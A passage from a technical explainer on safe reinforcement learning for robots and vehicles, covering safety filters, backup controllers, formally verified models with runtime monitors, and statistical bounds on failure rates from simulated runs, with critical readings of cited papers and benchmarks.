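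The one-line proof also depends on assumptions about the sensor, the motor and the filter's timing. The table shows what happens when one assumption fails and the others hold. In the last three rows the disturbance is exactly 0.2, which the proof allows.

| Assumption | How it fails | Result | A simulation shows this only if it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ never exceeds 0.2 | $d = 0.5$ | The cart settles at 1.3 | Disturbances above 0.2 |
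| The controller knows $x$ | The sensor reads 0.05 too low | The cart settles at 1.05 | The sensor error |
| The motor can deliver any $u$ | It can't reverse faster than 0.1 m/s | The cart passes 1 and keeps going at 0.1 m/s | The motor's limit |
| The filter acts continuously | $a = 10$, one action every 0.15 s | The cart goes from 0.90 to 1.05 in one step | The real control rate |

The last row concerns digital controllers, which measure the state, set an action and hold it until the next measurement. A large $a$ reduces the overshoot given by the formula above, but holding the action can take the cart further than the formula predicts. With $a = 10$, the formula gives a maximum position of only 1.03 even for $d = 0.5$. At $x = 0.90$, however, the filter allows $u = 10 \times 0.10 - 0.2 = 0.8$. If $d = 0.2$ and the controller holds this action for 0.15 seconds, the cart moves at 1 metre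 per second and reaches 1.05. Its velocity was within the limit when the filter checked it, but far above the limit for its new position by the end of the step.

When $d = D$, each step multiplies the distance to the wall by $1 - a\,\Delta t$, which here is −0.5. The cart can't cross the wall if $a\,\Delta t \le 1$, so with $a = 10$ the filter must act at least every 0.1 seconds. The guarantee in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) has a similar condition. It covers the moments when the controller acts, and it covers the time in between only if the dynamics are smooth enough and the control rate is high enough.

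A simulator can hide this failure too, if it recomputes the action every millisecond when the real controller does so every 150 milliseconds. But an engineer can look up the real control rate and copy it into the simulator, whereas the largest disturbance a cart will ever encounter is much harder to find out.

### Safety filters with a model of the system

For systems with several state variables, Yun and colleagues give the barrier condition in its standard form:

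$$\nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0.$$

Here $f$ describes how the system moves by itself, $g$ describes the effect of the action, and the increasing function $\alpha$ replaces multiplication by $a$. At each step the filter searches the actions that satisfy the inequality for the one closest to the learned controller's proposal. The inequality is linear in $u$, so a computer can usually do this in under a millisecond.

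Finding $h$ is harder. Distance to the wall works for a cart that can change its velocity instantly. A heavy cart moving fast will hit a wall 10 centimetres away whatever its motor does, so for that cart $h$ must also subtract the braking distance. For complicated systems, nobody can write down $h$ by inspection, and computing it takes a lot of computation. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that a standard exact method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, becomes infeasible above four state variables. Even a simplified drone that flies in a vertical plane has six.

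*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) was an early paper to combine barrier functions with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its filter starts from a rough model of the system and uses a Gaussian process, the statistical method also used in the lane-change paper, to learn the difference between the model and the observed motion. The uncertainty of that estimate replaces $D$. As the system gathers data, the uncertainty falls and the filter can allow less conservative actions.

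Cheng and colleagues tested this on two simulated systems. The first is a pendulum that must stay within 1 radian of upright, and the length and mass in its model are both 40% too high. In the second, the controller drives the fourth of five cars in a line and must keep at least 2 metres from its neighbours. The model of the cars leaves out drag. With the filter, neither of two learning algorithms broke a constraint at any point in training. Without it, both took the pendulum far outside its limit, and almost all the car trials had collisions.

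The wrong pendulum parameters make this a better test than one in which the model and the simulator agree exactly. But the guarantee holds only if the true dynamics lie within the estimated uncertainty. Cheng and colleagues give the example of an interval extending two standard deviations on each side, which contains the truth at a given state with 95% probability. Keeping a whole run safe is more demanding, because the intervals must hold at every state the system visits. They also assume that a valid safe set is available, which they call a significant assumption. If no available action satisfies the condition, for example because the motor is too weak, their filter picks the action that comes closest. The guarantee then covers only a larger set, which for the cart would include positions beyond the wall.

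Early in training, the filter held the pendulum near the edge of its safe region because it changed the learned controller's actions as little as possible. A poor controller with a good filter therefore spends much of its time where the safety margin is smallest and an error in the model does the most harm.

### Backup controllers

An engineer can also design a simple controller and prove that it keeps the system safe indefinitely in a small region, such as the states of a drone close to hovering. This avoids having to write down a barrier function for the whole safe set. Before the learned controller acts, a program predicts whether a backup controller could still bring the system to that region afterwards without leaving the safe set. If so, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes over, and it can still reach the region safely because the previous action passed the same check.

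PS2-RL, which Yun and colleagues released in June 2026, uses this idea inside a filter that changes the learned action only as much as needed to keep the escape route open. The backup controller is also trained by reinforcement learning. It needs no separate proof, because the filter predicts the backup's path at every step and relies only on paths that end in the verified region. A badly trained backup can recover from fewer states, which makes the system more conservative. In a drone task, the learned backup could recover from 84% of the relevant states, compared with 60% for a conventional one.

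Yun and colleagues simulated two tasks in which the target path deliberately leaves the safe set. A vehicle must stay within 1.8 metres of the lane's centre while its target swings out to 2.5 metres, and a drone must stay below a 3-metre ceiling while its target follows a vertical loop that reaches 3.5 metres. Each figure below comes from 10,000 episodes, 1,000 from each of ten training runs.

| Method | Comes with a safety proof | Safe episodes, lane | Safe episodes, drone |
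|---|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Model predictive shielding (an earlier backup method) | Yes | 97.8% | 100% |
| Large penalty for violations | No | 100% | 99.9% |
| Constrained policy optimisation | No | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Penalty that adapts during training | No | 30.0% | 58.6% |

The two methods at the bottom limit the average cost of violations, the weakest of the three forms of safety claim, and their results show how little that can mean. The middle rows are more instructive. A large penalty has no proof behind it, yet it gave a perfect record in the lane task. Model predictive shielding has a proof for known, deterministic dynamics, and it broke the constraint in about one lane episode in 45. Yun and colleagues report those violations for a controller that acts at discrete moments, so the cause may be the kind of timing gap that sent the cart to 1.05. A clean record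 doesn't identify a method with a valid guarantee, and a published theorem doesn't ensure a clean record. (The large penalty did have a cost: the vehicle strayed about twice as far from its target path as with PS2-RL.)

Yun and colleagues also removed the filter from the trained drone controller, and the share of safe episodes fell to zero. The network had learned to fly with the filter correcting it. The guarantee therefore applies only when the network and the filter run together.

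PS2-RL needs a deterministic model of the system, or a differentiable simulator, to predict where the backup would lead. In these experiments it had a correct one. If the program is also correct and the control rate is high enough, the theorem implies the 100% result, just as the cart never passes the wall when $d$ stays below 0.2. The 10,000 episodes are good evidence that the program is correct and that the method doesn't sacrifice much performance, but they don't show what happens when the drone is heavier than the model assumes. Yun and colleagues list uncertain dynamics and hardware tests as future work.

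### Learning the model from data

When no accurate model of the system is available, a program can learn one and estimate the model's uncertainty. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, combines this with a backup controller. At each step, a Gaussian process predicts the system's path if it took the learned action and the backup then took over. The predicted path is a sequence of regions that widen as uncertainty grows. The system takes the learned action only if every region lies inside the safe set and the last one lies where the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

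The guarantee is probabilistic. The designer tolerates a small chance of error at each step, and these chances add up over a run. With a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ per step, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least $1 - 1000 \times 10^{-4} = 0.90$.

The theorem depends on many conditions. The system must start where the backup is already safe, and the disturbances must have known limits. The dynamics must be smooth, meaning that similar states and actions lead to similar results. The Gaussian process must be well calibrated, so that its errors are rarely larger than its stated uncertainty suggests. The true distribution of predicted states must also be close enough to a normal distribution that the difference doesn't matter. Goodall checks this last condition empirically and finds it broadly holds in most of the test systems.

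At the end of training, the method was safe in every simulated test on all ten tasks, while the proved bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99. Early in training, it broke constraints because the Gaussian process had too little data to be well calibrated. These violations don't contradict the theorem, which assumes good calibration, but a real robot most needs protection at the start of training.

The hardest task, a one-legged hopping robot with 11 state variables, shows that a useless controller can have a perfect safety record. The backup took over at every step, and the robot collected the full reward of 1,000 for staying upright over 1,000 steps but apparently nothing for moving forward. Goodall attributes this to the small region in which the backup is provably safe. Goodall also designed the backup using a linear approximation of the simulator's own equations, so the method started with some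 knowledge of the dynamics it was meant to treat as unknown.

The printed method also seems to size each predicted region incorrectly, because it uses the cut-off for a single normally distributed variable. For a tolerance of $10^{-4}$ and 11 variables, the resulting region contains about 76% of a normal distribution, when it should contain 99.99%. The practical effect is much smaller than that gap suggests, because the chance of crossing any one flat boundary at a given step is still at most $10^{-4}$. But a safe set can have many boundaries and the prediction covers up to 100 steps, so the total chance of error could exceed the stated tolerance. The guarantee therefore also assumes that the proof is correct.

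### Verified models with runtime checks

A computer can check the proof. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer did this with a theorem prover called KeYmaera X. They modeled the system using a set of actions that the controller may choose from and differential equations for the physics. The theorem prover checks a proof that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, takes the system out of its safe states. The proof doesn't specify which allowed actions to take, so the controller uses reinforcement learning to find the efficient ones.

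Fulton and Platzer then derive two monitors from the verified model. The controller monitor removes unverified actions from the learner's options. The model monitor checks whether the system's latest behavior is consistent with the model's equations. If a car accelerates at a rate $A$ for $t$ seconds, for example, its new speed must equal its old speed plus $At$. As long as every observation fits the equations, the proof applies to the learned controller, both during and after training.

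If an observation doesn't fit the model, the algorithm lets the learner try any action, including unverified ones, on the grounds that a proof about the wrong model is a poor reason to restrict the learner. The safety guarantee then no longer applies, but Fulton and Platzer found in simulated cruise-control experiments that a reward for returning to states that fit the model reduced the number of unsafe states.

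This improves on a theorem that only states its assumptions, because the system detects when one of them fails. But no real speedometer will satisfy an exact equation, so a usable model must allow a range of outcomes. The width of that range plays the same role as $D$. The monitor raises constant false alarms if the range is too narrow, and the verified actions become very cautious if it is too wide.

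The monitor also reports a failure only after it has happened. For example, if the cart has $a = 1$, $D = 0.2$ and a control step of 0.1 seconds, and is at 0.99 when $d$ jumps to 0.5, the filter sets $u = -0.19$ and the cart moves right at 0.31 metres per second. By the next measurement it is at 1.021, so the monitor detects the broken assumption and the broken constraint at the same moment. Engineers can check assumptions this way on an aircraft in flight, but only if there is enough room left to react.

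### Constrained policy updates

The last route does without a model and makes its claim about training. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, treats the network's parameters $\theta$ somewhat as the cart example treats position. Let $V(\theta)$ be the expected safety cost of a controller minus its budget, so that $V \le 0$ means the controller meets the constraint. Each update moves the parameters in a direction $\xi$ that must satisfy

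$$\alpha V(\theta) + \nabla V(\theta)^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le 0.$$

Without the last term, this is the barrier condition again with $h = -V$. The closer the controller is to its budget, the less an update may increase the cost. The last term adds a safety allowance for the size of the step, where $\beta$ is a positive number that the designer chooses.

The program can't calculate $V$ or its gradient exactly, so it estimates them from $N$ runs. The theorem states that, with high probability, a controller that starts out safe stays close to its budget throughout training, provided that $N$ is large, the steps are small and the estimates have little systematic error. For a network with $n$ parameters, one of the requirements is

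$$N \ge \frac{2\,n\,B^2 \ln(4n/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $B$ limits each component of the estimated gradient, $\epsilon$ is the tolerated sampling error and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure per update. A network with 100,000 parameters, with $B = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$ as illustrative values, would need about 350 million runs for each update.

The paper's experiments don't meet this condition. The paper states that they also break the theorem's limit on step size, that the systematic errors have no tight bounds, and that the proved safety levels are loose compared with the safety the controllers achieved. In the crawling task described below, the constraint becomes stricter during training, which the analysis doesn't cover directly.

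The demonstrations are still impressive. In simulation, the researchers trained controllers to make a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walk, crawl and squat within limits on its posture. When walking, it had to keep its base at least 0.67 metres high and tilted no more than 0.35 radians to either side. They trained another controller to fly a small Crazyflie drone between moving obstacles. They randomly varied conditions such as friction, thrust and command delays during training, then ran controllers on the physical robots with no further learning. The drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena. In simulation, the method violated constraints far less often than the same learning algorithm trained without constraints. In the squatting task, a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the method removes the need to search for the right penalty.

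These robots are better evidence for the training method than simulation alone, though the main text gives no count of hardware runs or failures. The theorem's conditions didn't hold, so the theorem can't guarantee that the robots are safe, and the robots aren't evidence for the theorem. A reader could easily assume that the proof explains why the humanoid works, because both appear in the same paper.

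### A comparison with the assumptions in place

Krasowski and colleagues compared three ways of using a verified safe set. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, either random or from a backup controller. Projection picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one, as the barrier filters above do. Masking lets the learner choose only among safe actions. They tested each approach with five learning algorithms and ten training runs per algorithm, on a simulated pendulum and a drone flying in a vertical plane. All three used the same verified set, which makes the comparison fair.

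None of the methods with a safety check broke a constraint. On the drone task, the three unprotected algorithms that choose from a continuous range of actions had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training. The two that choose from a short list of actions had much lower rates, and one of them had no violations, although it had no proof of safety. On the pendulum task, none of the unprotected algorithms violated the constraint after training.

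Krasowski and colleagues drew the drone's disturbances from the same bounded set that their verification assumes. A correct program can't fail within that set, so the zero failures for the protected methods confirm only that the programs were correct.

The comparison is more informative about how the methods affect learning, which no theorem had settled in advance. On average, replacement earned the most reward. With one algorithm, projection changed about half of the drone's actions, while replacement with random safe actions changed about 5%. The theorem also assumes exact numbers, whereas the program rounds them. The resulting small errors sometimes left projection's optimiser with no solution, so the programmers had to provide a fallback.

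Krasowski and colleagues also surveyed the literature and found 47 papers on reinforcement learning with hard guarantees. Only a few of them report physical experiments.

### What a conditional guarantee is good for

A good safety theorem replaces a hard question with an easier one. This makes its guarantee useful even though it holds only if a list of assumptions is true, and simulations tend to take that list for granted. It is hard to find out by experiment whether the cart will ever hit the wall, because failures may be rare and each one is a crash. With the theorem, an engineer can instead check whether the disturbance ever exceeds 0.2 metres per second, a single physical quantity that can be measured in the middle of the track at no risk.

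An engineer can also use the theorem to calculate how much a broken assumption matters, which a hundred successful runs alone would not allow. If $d$ peaks at 0.3 instead of 0.2, the cart with $a = 1$ passes the edge by at most 0.1 metres. An engineer who is unsure of the 0.2 bound can therefore set the filter's edge at 0.9 metres and still protect a wall at 1 metre.

However, choosing a very large $D$ for safety can prevent the controller from doing its task. With $D = 0.5$, the cart can't get past the middle of the track even when there is no disturbance. Krasowski and colleagues give the extreme case of a car that satisfies its constraints by standing at the side of the road forever.

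The reply works better for some assumptions than for others. The control rate is easy to check. A bound on disturbances is harder, because past values don't rule out a larger one in the future, and estimating model error from data is itself a problem. Krasowski and colleagues require the model to be "conformant", meaning that it covers all safety-relevant behavior of the real system, and the sensors to be accurate within known limits. For a car that relies on cameras, the second requirement may be harder to establish than anything in the proof. Assumption 1 of the lane-change paper is harder still to check, because it is that suitable weights exist in every circumstance, and there is nothing an engineer could measure to confirm this.

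The property that a theorem guarantees needs the same scrutiny. Krasowski and colleagues note that researchers often weaken it to "legal" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable collisions that somebody else causes. This is sensible, since no controller can prevent them all, but a passenger might expect "provably safe" to cover them.

Engineers can also enforce some assumptions. If a drone's safety proof assumes wind of at most 10 metres per second, the operator can forbid take-off when the forecast is above 7.

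## Many simulated runs and what their statistics support

Engineers who have no proof of safety, or can't check the assumptions of the one they have, can run a simulator many times and count the failures. If the runs meet certain conditions, the count puts an upper bound on the failure probability in the simulator. Whether the bound also holds for the real machine depends on the simulator's accuracy, which the count doesn't measure.

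### What a clean record shows

The zero-failure bound used for the lane-change example, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, falls quickly at first and then very slowly as $n$ grows. The last column below gives the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 later uses if the true failure probability equals the bound.

| Runs, none of them a failure | 95% upper bound on failure probability | Chance of a failure in 1,000 uses |
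|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | over 99.9% |
| 299 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 63% |
| about 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |
| about 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 0.1% |

Beyond a few dozen runs, the bound is close to $3/n$, so making it ten times lower takes ten times as many runs. Three million runs may be feasible with a simple simulator but not with a detailed one, so engineers also use methods that steer the simulator towards rare failures.

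The last column comes from $1 - (1-p)^N$, the chance of at least one failure in $N$ independent uses. If the failure probability is one in a thousand, a car that changes lanes 1,000 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and so does a fleet of 1,000 cars that each change lanes once. To support a claim that the risk over 1,000 uses is below 1%, an engineer needs about 300,000 clean runs, a hundred times as many as for the "one in a thousand" claim.

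These are upper bounds, not estimates. Even a perfect controller would have a bound of 25.9% after ten runs, so a weak bound is no reason to think that the controller is bad.

### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson bound extends the calculation to records with failures. If $k$ of $n$ runs failed, the bound is the largest $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \ge 0.05.$$

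The left side is the chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer when the failure probability is $p$. With $k = 0$ it reduces to $(1-p)^n$, the earlier formula. To show that the failure probability is at most 1%, a tester needs 299 runs with no failures, 473 with one, or 628 with two. One failure doesn't rule out a good bound, but if the engineers retrain the controller in response, the count starts again from zero.

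*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives an equivalent bound for robots. The bound depends only on the number of runs and failures, so a robot hand with 20 joints needs no more runs than a cart on a track, whereas the exact reachability methods become infeasible above four state variables. The controller can be a neural network of any size, and the simulator can include collisions, friction and other effects that make proofs difficult.

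They also give a bound that uses more information from each run than whether it passed or failed. For safety margins, it means that after 299 runs an engineer can say, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of further runs will have a margin no worse than the smallest one seen. If that margin was 0.12 metres, this claim is stronger than "no failures in 299 runs" and requires no extra runs. Up to 1% of runs could still have a smaller margin, and the bound doesn't limit how much smaller. To bound the average severity of the worst runs, the engineer must already know a limit on how bad a run can get, because a very rare catastrophe could otherwise dominate the average.

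### Conditions on the runs

The formulas assume that the runs are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the outcome of another. Suppose a tester simulates 10 road layouts 100 times each, and the outcome depends almost entirely on the layout. A thousand clean runs then provide little more information than ten, and the bound should be near 26% rather than 0.3%. In the extreme case, a simulator with no randomness repeats the same run each time it restarts from the same state.

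In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) show the same effect on physical robots that had learned to fold a shirt. They ran each of two controllers five times from each of five starting arrangements. Both controllers always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. The 25 runs per controller are informative about those five arrangements, but five arrangements are a small sample of the ways a shirt can lie on a table.

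The runs must also cover the real operating conditions in the right proportions. Suppose that 1% of real trips meet ice, and that a controller fails on half of those and never otherwise. Its true failure probability is 0.5%. A simulator without ice will produce 2,995 runs without a failure and a bound of 0.1%, a fifth of the true probability. Including some ice isn't enough if the proportion is wrong. A tester who draws wind speeds evenly between 0 and 10 metres per second is assuming that real wind speeds are distributed that way, even if nobody has checked.

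The third condition is that nobody used the runs for tuning. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager imagine 100 identical controllers, each with its own set of runs and its own bound. The bounds differ by luck, so choosing the controller with the lowest bound means choosing the luckiest set of runs. If each bound is correct 95% of the time, the chance that the lowest one is correct can fall to $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. With 20 candidates it can fall to 36%.

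The proposed remedy is to raise the confidence level of each individual bound to $0.95^{1/m}$ for $m$ candidates. With 20 candidates that is 99.74%, and each candidate needs 594 clean runs for a 1% bound instead of 299. A test of the correction used 20 plans for turning an egg in a simulated robot hand, with 30 runs per plan and a target confidence of 80%. Over 500 repetitions, only the corrected bound met the target.

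A remedy that takes less computation is to choose the best performer first and then test it on new runs. Yun and colleagues did this in the comparison of safety filters described earlier. They used ten episodes to choose one saved version of each controller, then discarded those results and ran 1,000 new episodes.

Choosing when to stop testing is a less obvious form of tuning. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, warn against running a robot until enough favourable outcomes have accumulated. They recommend writing down, before the first run, the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting conditions. Testers who want to stop early can use confidence sequences, bounds designed to stay valid however often they check the results.

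### Many runs or many training seeds

Reinforcement learning adds a second source of randomness. A training seed is the number that fixes the random choices during training, such as the network's starting weights. Changing the seed produces a different controller, which may be much better or worse, even if the algorithm stays the same. Running one trained controller many times therefore tests only that controller, and evaluating the training method requires testing controllers trained with many different seeds.

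Yun and colleagues' 10,000 episodes per method came from ten seeds. For somebody who wants to deploy one of those ten controllers, its 1,000 episodes are the relevant sample. For somebody who wants to train an eleventh, the sample size is ten. If all ten are safe, the first row of the table applies, and statistics alone can't exclude that a quarter of training attempts would give an unsafe controller. (For the method with a safety proof, the theorem provides further support.)

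In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra seeds help. They trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight simulated tasks, and calculated the 95% confidence interval of the final score from subsets of the seeds. On average, the interval extended 90% of the mean score to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. After that it narrowed slowly. On the hardest tasks it still extended about 30% with 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed altogether. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to agree.

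Results from too few training runs have misled researchers in the field before. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues calculated in 2021 that comparing average scores from five training runs per task, on a standard set of Atari games, would more than half the time show an improvement where none existed.

### CORE-RL: an acceptance test for sealed controllers

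A company that buys a finished controller cares about that controller, not the training method. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, October 2026) proposed an acceptance test for this situation. The vendor supplies the controller as a sealed program or a remote service, so the buyer can only send it measurements and receive actions.

Each run gets a single verdict. It is a failure if the controller misses its task goal, or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget $d$:

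$$F = 1 \quad\text{if the goal is missed or}\quad \sum_t c_t > d.$$

Combining the two conditions prevents a controller from passing by doing nothing or by ending each run before it can cause damage. GS and colleagues accept a controller if the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the probability of $F = 1$ is at most 5%. They use a 90% confidence level for nine noise settings together, which requires about 98.9% for each one.

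The experiments used 12 controllers, one trained with each of four algorithms on each of three simulated tasks. In one task, a four-legged "ant" must run without exceeding a speed limit. In the other two, a car and a simple "point" robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards. Two of the algorithms, PPO and TRPO, are standard and ignore the safety cost. The other two are their Lagrangian versions, which add a penalty for the safety cost and adjust that penalty during training to keep the average cost within a budget. The table gives the upper bounds after 10,000 runs per controller with no added noise.

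| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 81.8% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| TRPO | 99.9% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.0% (accepted) | 5.1% | 3.3% (accepted) |

Only two of the 12 passed. If GS and colleagues had counted only task failures, nine would have passed, and if they had counted only safety failures, five would have. The TRPO-Lagrangian car would have passed either test separately but failed the joint one. It failed in 4.6% of runs, below the 5% threshold, but 10,000 runs were too few to show with enough confidence that its true failure rate was below 5%. Without the correction for testing nine settings, the upper bound on that rate would have been about 4.9%, and the car would have passed.

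GS and colleagues then added random noise to the measurements that the controller received and to the actions it sent. They scaled the noise to 0%, 5% or 10% of each quantity's range, which gives a grid of nine settings with 10,000 runs in each. These are the observed failure rates of the two accepted controllers under normally distributed noise:

| Sensor noise | Actuator noise | Ant | Point robot |
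|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 0 | 5% | 13.1% | 3.1% |
| 0 | 10% | 36.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 0 | 92.0% | 38.9% |
| 10% | 10% | 92.5% | 68.2% |

The ant passed the test only when there was no noise. The point robot tolerated noisy actuators but failed at every level of sensor noise. With 5% sensor noise and no actuator noise, the ant would have scored perfectly on a test of safety alone, because it never exceeded its safety budget in 10,000 runs. But it failed its task in 92% of those runs, and its average reward fell from 2,863 to −52.

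For the car, GS and colleagues also changed the simulated physics. Scaling mass and friction up or down by 25% made little difference to the TRPO-Lagrangian controller, whose failure rate stayed between 4.6% and 5.3%. A "mild" change to the course layout raised it to 18.9%. Delaying the controller's actions by up to five steps slightly lowered its failure rate, and it passed in seven of the nine delayed settings. The paper's main text nevertheless describes it as unreliable under delay.

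Several features of the test make an acceptance weaker evidence of safety. One is the budget $d$, which is 100, although the Lagrangian algorithms trained the controllers to keep their average cost below 25. In the speed-limit task, where each step over the limit costs 1, an ant can break the limit 100 times in a run and still count as safe. GS and colleagues report that under a kind of bounded noise that both accepted controllers mostly tolerated, the upper bound averaged over nine settings was 3.2% for the ant and 3.3% for the point robot. With a budget of 25, the averages rise to 80% and 48%. A controller trained to keep its average cost near 25 will often exceed 25 in a single run, so the increase is a consequence of training on averages, not a quirk of the test.

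The bounded noise that GS and colleagues call adversarial did far less harm than random noise. The ant failed in 3% of runs under adversarial sensor noise of 6%, and in 91% under evenly distributed random noise of 5%. If the adversarial noise were the worst case, it would cause at least as many failures as smaller random noise on the same scale. So either the scales differ or the attack is weak, and in both cases the adversarial results are poor evidence of robustness.

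The bounds also apply only to the nine points on each grid. A controller that passes at 0% and 5% noise may well pass at 3%, but concluding this requires assuming that its performance varies smoothly with noise, which the statistics don't establish. Because GS and colleagues trained each controller with a single seed, the tables don't show that TRPO-Lagrangian is a safer algorithm than the others, but this limitation doesn't matter to a buyer of one sealed controller.

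Finally, their advice on saving effort can invalidate the stated confidence level. They calculate that showing a failure probability below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three. They suggest starting with few runs and adding more only while acceptance still looks feasible. But the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that the number of runs is fixed in advance. A tester who checks at 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs, and stops at the first pass, will accept a controller whose true failure probability is exactly 5% about 20% of the time, twice the stated error rate. This doesn't affect their own results, which use 10,000 runs throughout.

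### The standard benchmarks

GS and colleagues took their tasks from Safety-Gymnasium (2023), which Tomilin and colleagues describe as the most widely used benchmark for safe reinforcement learning with continuous actions. It succeeded OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019), in which simulated robots navigate around hazards, and added locomotion tasks with speed limits. A separate suite, safe-control-gym (2022), covers reinforcement learning and other learning-based control methods. CRAX, a newer benchmark in the style of Safety-Gymnasium, runs on graphics processors. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times higher than Safety-Gymnasium's on the three tasks they share.

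Tomilin and colleagues write that most experiments in the field bound the expected total cost of an episode, the weakest of the three forms of safety claim. They do the same. In CRAX, a robot incurs cost when it touches a hazard, exceeds a speed limit, rises above a height limit, puts a forbidden leg on the ground or leaves the permitted area. They call a controller safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. With ten seeds per method, and 24 combinations of task and difficulty, some of their results are:

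| Method | Combinations in which it was safe | Combinations in which it earned the most reward of any safe method |
|---|---|---|
| PPO (ignores cost) | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS (limits how far each update can move the controller) | 83% | 6 |
| P3O (raises a penalty while the constraint is broken) | 71% | 8 |

No method was best throughout. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget almost everywhere but earned little reward, and the methods with the highest rewards exceeded it in a sixth to a third of the combinations. When the controllers had to work from camera images, no method, including plain PPO with no safety constraint, learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. Some of the differences between methods may reflect tuning. On one task, changing one general PPO setting raised the reward of three safe methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81.

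Meeting this table's definition of "safe" is far from enough to justify deploying a robot. An average cost below 25 is compatible with a violation in every episode. Even for a controller with no violations in 128 episodes, the upper bound on the failure probability would be 2.3%. The benchmark is good for its intended purpose of comparing training methods, and Tomilin and colleagues note that it leaves other kinds of safety claim unexplored.

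### What papers report

Ten seeds now seems to be a common choice in careful work. Tomilin and colleagues and Yun and colleagues both use ten, as does *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which reports 99% confidence intervals calculated by a normal approximation. That approximation is reasonable for average rewards but unreliable for failure rates close to zero. If none of the ten seeds produces a failure, the approximation gives an interval of zero width, implying certainty, while the exact upper bound on the failure rate is 25.9%. GS and colleagues chose the Clopper–Pearson bound for this reason.

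Papers elsewhere in robotics often report much less. Kress-Gazit and colleagues complain that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information on the number of runs, the starting conditions or the definition of success. They give worked examples but don't count papers, so they don't establish how common each omission is. Vincent and colleagues (2024) write that evaluations with fewer than 50 runs are common for robots that learn from demonstrations. Even 50 successes in 50 runs would leave a failure probability of about 6% possible.

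The missing run counts matter because a percentage means little without them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a robot that flips and serves a pancake. One controller succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and another in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that all success rates were equally likely before any runs, they calculate an 11% chance that the second controller is better. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, that chance would be almost zero.

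*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, finds similar gaps in recent evaluations. One robot-testing project ran thousands of trials across seven institutions but reported neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per controller. Another evaluated hundreds of test sets with only one training seed and one evaluation seed for each method. The survey quotes a robotics team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise". It also reports that a difference between two controllers that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took only 18 when testers scored each attempt on a continuous scale. Safety margins are also continuous, so reporting only "safe" or "unsafe" discards information that has already been collected.

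These surveys are mostly about physical robots, where a small number of runs is easier to excuse because each run takes time and may break something. A paper that shows one simulated run could usually show a thousand with some more computing time.

### Simulator error

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager's first assumption is that the simulator represents the real system's behaviour exactly, including its randomness. They say this never holds in practice. If the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, they correct for the difference by adding $\alpha$ to the ordinary upper bound.

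With $\alpha$ at 2%, the corrected bound is 3% after 299 clean runs, 2.1% after 2,995 and 2.0001% after three million. The first few hundred runs are very useful, but after a few thousand almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the simulator. A simulator with the wrong tyre model makes the same error in every run, so more runs don't average it out as they do random variation.

To test the correction, Vincent, Feldman and Schwager treated one version of a simulated ant as the simulator and another, with a different spread of starting positions, as reality. The corrected bound held at its stated confidence level whenever the difference in failure probability between the two was at most $\alpha$. They could measure that difference here because they could run "reality" 10,000 times.

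Engineers with a real machine rarely have that option, and they can't learn $\alpha$ from more simulated runs. Varying the simulator's parameters, as GS and colleagues did with mass and friction, covers errors in those parameters but not physics that the simulator leaves out. The simulator in the earlier cart example left out the strongest pushes, so $\alpha$ could be as large as 1 even though three million clean runs would give a bound of one in a million.

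## Searching a simulator for failures

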